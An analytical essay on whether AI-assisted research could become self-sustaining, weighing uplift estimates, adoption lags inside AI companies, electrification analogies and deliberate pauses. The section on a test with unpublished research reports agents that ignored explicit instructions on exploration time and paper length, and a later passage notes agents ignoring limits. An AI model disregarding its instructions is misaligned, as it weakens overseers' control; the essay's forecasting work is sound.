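Uplift also helps determine whether AI progress could accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and say it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability.

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. For the last quantity they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Further improvements are harder to find, so progress slows unless each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. To prevent that slowdown, each point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

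Cunningham and colleagues are least certain about how much capability raises research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the Anthropic survey would suggest, each point added about 9%. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x gives about 6% per point. Reaching the threshold for a self-sustaining loop would have taken an uplift of 11x or 12x. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger, because recent models have helped research much more per point than early ones did.

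Kokotajlo's inputs allow a similar calculation. The index is rising by about 15 points a year. If coding uplift is 2x and its excess over 1x doubles every five months, each point now raises uplift by about 6%. As uplift grows, subtracting one matters less and the increase per point approaches 11%, which is still short of 15%. A doubling time of 3.5 months would eventually bring it to about 16%. These figures are also for coding uplift, which is larger than the rise in total research effort. Takeoff could still be fast for other reasons, such as growing compute, but these uplift figures alone don't imply an explosion.

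Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the same quantity from spending. Under their assumptions, it equals the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, companies would have to spend half of their R&D budgets on running AI researchers if that number is 0.3, and their entire budgets if it is 0.15. There are no public data on the current share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

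A constant adoption lag hardly affects the 9%, because the uplift at both ends of the comparison then comes from earlier models that are about the same number of points apart. The lag changes how quickly each improvement feeds back into research, but the condition depends on how much of it feeds back. Bottlenecks do affect the condition, as in the "growth spurts" Cunningham and colleagues describe, where AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast, and the acceleration then stops unless AI also starts to improve the other algorithms.

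The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reaches a similar view with less formal methods. He sees a clear gain in researchers' productivity but doubts it is big enough to speed up progress much.

### What a two-year lag would imply

The growth of uplift puts some limits on how long the adoption lag inside AI companies can be. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x today and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. If engineers always got the benefit of a new model exactly two years late, the uplift two years from now would come entirely from models that exist today. Uplift minus one would double 4.8 times in those 24 months, from 1 to about 28, so today's models would give an uplift of about 29x once fully adopted. That is more than the 20x that Kokotajlo assigns to the Automated Coder (AC).

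Few people who expect long delays also believe that current models could nearly replace a company's software engineers. Those who don't believe this have to reject at least one of the inputs that imply it. The table gives the uplift that current models would eventually provide under different assumptions.

| Constant lag | 2x today, 5-month doubling | 1.4x today, 5-month doubling | 2x today, 8-month doubling | 2x today, 3.5-month doubling |
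|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3x | 1.9x | 2.7x | 4.3x |
| 12 months | 6.3x | 3.1x | 3.8x | 12x |
| 24 months | 29x | 12x | 9x | 117x |
| Lag at which today's models reach 20x | 21 months | 28 months | 34 months | 15 months |

If uplift is 1.4x, or if it grows more slowly, a two-year lag no longer implies that today's models are past the AC threshold. At the lower bound of 1.04x, the same lag would imply an eventual uplift of only about 2x. The 29x estimate is at least as uncertain as its inputs, and the evidence on uplift is too poor to rule out any of these starting values except perhaps the lowest.

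The argument also depends on the trend continuing for two more years. If the lag is constant, future uplift depends on models that already exist, but those models may not be as good as the trend requires. Under the AI Futures Model's formulas, an uplift of 29x means that AI can do about 99% of coding tasks. If today's models can do only 80%, full adoption would raise the uplift to 3.3x at most, and with a constant lag the trend would have to flatten within about six months. Someone who believes in a two-year lag could accept this and forecast a long plateau, but they would then disagree with Kokotajlo about the trend as well as the lag.

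Even an uplift above 20x would not prove that today's models amount to an AC, because engineers might still be doing a few tasks that no model can do.

The weakest assumption is that the lag is constant. If it were always two years, engineers in August 2026 would be benefiting from models from August 2024, six months before Claude Code existed. In August 2024, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. It now writes most of it, and code per person rose sharply within months of new models arriving. Engineers at Anthropic therefore don't wait two years for the first benefits of a model, though the lag may be different elsewhere.

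Engineers may still wait a long time for the last of each model's gains. If they get half of each model's gain immediately, they might get the other half two years later, after their company has changed how it plans, reviews and approves work. With Kokotajlo's medians, today's models would eventually give an uplift of about 2.9x under this assumption, far below the AC threshold. Because new models improve quickly, the delayed half of older models' gains would make up less than 4% of the gain that engineers have now. Their uplift would follow almost the same path as with a constant lag of about five months.

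## Arguments for a delay of months and for a delay of years

Engineers at AI companies seem to get the first benefits of a new model within weeks or months, but the uplift data don't show how long the full benefits take. People who expect a delay of years usually argue from history that general-purpose technologies spread slowly because organisations have to rebuild themselves around them. They hold that AI is such a technology and that research organisations are no exception. People who expect a delay of months reply that AI companies are unusual because they both develop the technology and use it.

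### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The usual historical example is the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why American factories showed no large gain in productivity until about four decades after the first power stations opened in the early 1880s. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced it with one big electric motor kept the shafts, the belts and the building designed around them, and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. Many owners put off this change for years because their old factories still worked.

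*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes how reorganising firms around a new technology distorts productivity statistics. Firms spend heavily on retraining and new procedures, but official figures count little of this as investment. Measured productivity therefore stalls or falls while firms are paying for the changes, then jumps when the changes raise output.

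The same could happen inside an AI company. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive, but they spend a fifth of their time building tools and review procedures for it. Their research output is only 1.2 times what it was before. Once they finish that work, output rises to 1.5 times the original level without any new model.

Electrification is only one case, and it is hard to infer a typical delay from the wider record, which is mixed. The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification helped people predict the delayed payoff from computers, but he would give equal weight to two other episodes. One is the productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technology. The other is the boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early.

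The four decades are also an average over a whole sector, including its slowest firms, whereas a takeoff forecast depends on the lag at the leading AI company. If the times firms take to reorganise are spread evenly between 2 and 40 years, the average is 21 years, but the leader takes only 2.

### Whether AI spreads the same way

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will follow this pattern. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Next, early adopters start using the products, for example to make simple apps. Finally, people and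 institutions adapt, which can require changes to organisations and laws that no single user can make.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They warn that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a product can reach hundreds of millions of people long before many of them use it for much. Their main example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. O'Reilly reports figures from Narayanan, attributed to OpenAI's chief executive, that almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users used them on a given day.

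But the example also shows that a lag can end quickly. According to the same guide, use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Before that, most of these users had only needed to pick a thinking model from a menu, with no workflow to redesign.

Other delays in the guide are harder to remove. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Doctors have to consider malpractice liability and professional codes. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from not modernising is obvious. The guide also argues that earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of many workflows, so the parts AI speeds up are often not the bottleneck.

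These examples are good evidence that AI will spread slowly through medicine and government, but weaker evidence about software, where users face fewer rules and can undo most mistakes.

### Whether research organisations are an exception

A two-year lag in AI research also requires AI companies to behave like other organisations, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite claim. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, would not be an exception to the usual patterns of diffusion. The reason given in the AI as Normal Technology guide is that many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design can't remove them. This argument is mostly about what happens after a company has better AI. The company could reorganise its own research in a month even if the economy took decades to change.

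They do see one way the outside world could slow the development of AI itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AI 2027, where a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, where research and real-world use have to inform each other. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra gives the examples of self-driving cars and agents that book travel, which have to fail in real conditions before their developers can fix them. Collecting these failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

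For AI research, though, a company can try agents under real conditions internally, without needing a customer to accept the risk. An agent that writes bad training code wastes some computing time and an afternoon of an engineer's work. The risk is a more serious limit for the largest training runs, where one mistake can waste weeks.

In a later essay, published in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. So the delay comes from the organisation using the technology rather than the technology, and the argument applies more to some organisations than to others. An AI company's delay falls somewhere between a lone attacker's and a hospital's. The table compares the main causes of delay.

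| Cause of slow adoption | In the wider economy | Inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Old equipment that still works | Factories built around a steam engine | Mostly absent, since the work is done in software |
| Rules and liability | Medicine, air traffic control | Few for internal coding, though security rules matter |
| Users who don't know what AI can do | Thinking models that few people selected | Weak, since the staff build and test the models |
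| Failures needed from real use | Self-driving cars | Weak for code, stronger for large training runs |
| Work that has to be reorganised | A motor for every machine | Present in code review, chip allocation and the choice of experiments |

Only the need to reorganise work applies strongly to AI companies. David's account centred on that need, so the history still has some relevance. But factory owners had to put up new buildings, while an AI company mostly has to change permissions, procedures and habits. This should take much less than 40 years, although the history doesn't show whether it would take three months or two years.

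### A test on unpublished research

In 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues directly tested AI's ability to do research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how they gave frontier agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, computing resources and thousands of dollars of credit for AI models. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results.

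The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of trying something else. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

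Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. The result is also mainly evidence that the AI lacked ability, which a company can't fix by adopting AI faster. One reader of the post objected that some failures, such as poor budgeting of time, might come from the scaffolding around the model. If better scaffolding would let the same model succeed, part of the delay would be an adoption lag.

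In the post, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI companies already use agents productively to make AI more efficient, and they expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, because they expect the remaining bottlenecks to limit the overall speedup. They had already conceded in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Their case against fast AI research therefore depends on AI's abilities and on bottlenecks, and it is compatible with an adoption lag of weeks.

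Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for a similar gap in ability. They give a 30% chance that the step from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. One possible reason is that it is much easier to check whether code works than whether research is valuable. They guess that human researchers would need about five years to solve such a problem. With the SC's multiplier of 5, that becomes one year, but only if the company is already making full use of its SC.

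### The case for months

An AI company's own staff can use a new model without the company first having to win over customers. Its engineers know the model's strengths and can change the model or the tools when something doesn't work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* claimed in February 2026 that the leading US companies had begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering. It predicted that their effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

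Using that many agents would be evidence of fast adoption, but not necessarily of much faster research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the current use of AI in AI research as the start of a feedback loop, while others see it as the use of ordinary tools in work that people still direct. Both groups could accept a short lag, since they disagree mainly about how much the tools help.

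When an AI developer uses its own agents, the chips running them can't also serve paying customers. If customers pay well and the internal gain is uncertain, the company may sensibly choose to automate its own research slowly.

Another reason to expect a delay of months is that new models fit existing tools. An engineer who works with a coding agent can often switch it to a better model in minutes. In the factory analogy, the company has already put a motor on every machine and only has to replace them with better ones. This argument is strong when the new model does the same work better, but weaker when it can take over a different kind of work. If an agent that used to write functions can now run a week of experiments, the company has to decide how many chips the agent may use, who checks its results and when it may stop a run. Many of the gains that AI 2027 forecasts from a superhuman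 coder need changes like these.

The *Takeoff speeds report* considers that adoption delays might shrink as AI improves, partly because more capable AI can do some of the integration itself. Suppose a reorganisation takes nine months, six for engineering and three for decisions by managers. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the whole reorganisation takes 3.6 months. Even if the engineering took no time, the reorganisation would still take three months. AI can advise the managers, but a team that is about to lose its chips will probably still want to make its case to a person.

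This also assumes that the AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised. Agents that ignore explicit limits, as in the test on unpublished papers, need closer supervision, which takes time to set up. An agent can write its own connection to a company's codebase, but the company still has to decide whether to trust it with access.

So for coding, a delay of months seems much more likely than one of years. It is less clear how long the delay would be for handing over research decisions to AI. No company has done that on a large scale for long enough to show how long it takes, and the adoption of the electric motor is a poor guide to how quickly people come to trust a machine's judgement.

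### Erdil and Barnett on automating research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, questions whether research would be the main use of AI. They estimate that private and public R&D together accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. They conclude that most AI systems will do work other than R&D, because most of the money is in that work.

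Averages for the whole economy are weak evidence about how an AI company will use its own models, because R&D is a central activity of an AI company and determines how good its next model will be. Erdil and Barnett also point out that much of the value of research goes to outsiders, but a company racing its competitors may care more about getting a better model first. Their point matters more for how companies divide scarce chips between research and customers.

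Their second argument is that fully automating R&D takes a very wide range of abilities. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, need abstract reasoning alone. The others involve things like handling toxic materials, using laboratory equipment and coordinating with other people. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have automated a large share of ordinary jobs.

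Medical research is a poor match for AI software research, which needs no microscopes or tissue samples. But both involve long projects, awkward software and work with colleagues, so the argument still partly applies. It is about when AI will be able to do the whole job, so it supports a later date for that milestone rather than a longer adoption lag afterwards.

AI 2027 argues that research can speed up long before AI does all of it. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, a superhuman coder makes research five times faster while human scientists still choose the experiments.

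The two sides also disagree about compute. Erdil and Barnett think research needs data from experiments as well as ideas, so faster thinking helps less and less if the number of chips is fixed. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research has the same elasticity, they say, acceleration from software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that there is no good estimate for AI research.

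Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on informal polls instead. They estimate that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their present speed, and extrapolate to 22% with a thirtieth. Researchers who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own thinking time, so progress would be 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. The 40% is a guess, lower than the 60% median in a poll of six safety researchers, whose work probably needs less compute.

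With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, a Cobb-Douglas formula implies that researchers who are 30 times faster speed up R&D by a factor of 6.5, close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 7. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.7, the factor is only 3.6, and even infinitely fast researchers could not raise it above 6.4. Much of the disagreement between the two views therefore depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured.

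That number also affects which adoption lag matters for takeoff. If software research can accelerate with a fixed supply of chips, AI can advance quickly while hospitals and factories are still learning to use it, and only the lag inside the leading companies matters much. If Erdil and Barnett are right, continued progress needs many more chips, and AI can help supply them only if firms throughout the semiconductor industry and beyond use it. Those firms' slow reorganisation would then slow AI progress too, and David's example of the factories would become more relevant to the forecasts.

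### Deliberate delay

A company may also hold back AI that it could use. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model designed to work for long periods on its own, and later paused tool use by its most capable models. Such pauses add to the delay between ability and use. Better AI may speed up adoption by shortening the time it takes to reorganise a team, but it may also make pauses longer or more likely if the company considers the new model more dangerous.

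How far a pause sets a company back depends on how much AI help it gives up, as with an adoption lag. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the company works without it for three months, it loses about five weeks of progress. At AI 2027's multiplier of 25 for an SAR, the same pause loses it almost the full three months. The company loses less if it can keep using older models, and more if it also stops training new ones.

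Competition limits how much one company's pause changes forecasts of when a milestone is first reached anywhere. If a rival is two months behind and keeps going, a six-month pause by the leader delays the milestone by about two months. This limit doesn't apply if all companies pause.

The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes such pauses. The group considers this more informative than guessing how likely each level of slowdown is. Readers who want actual dates have to make that guess themselves. For example, a 30% chance that pauses delay progress by a year makes the expected date 3.6 months later.

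It isn't always clear which pauses the condition excludes. If a company stops using a model because it can't yet keep the model within its instructions, the obstacle is at least partly technical. The forecasters would also have to keep pauses out of their evidence. Kokotajlo's comparison with AI 2027 uses the pace of real events, and every pause lowers that pace. Unless he corrects for this, projecting the slower pace forward would build further pauses into a forecast meant to exclude them.
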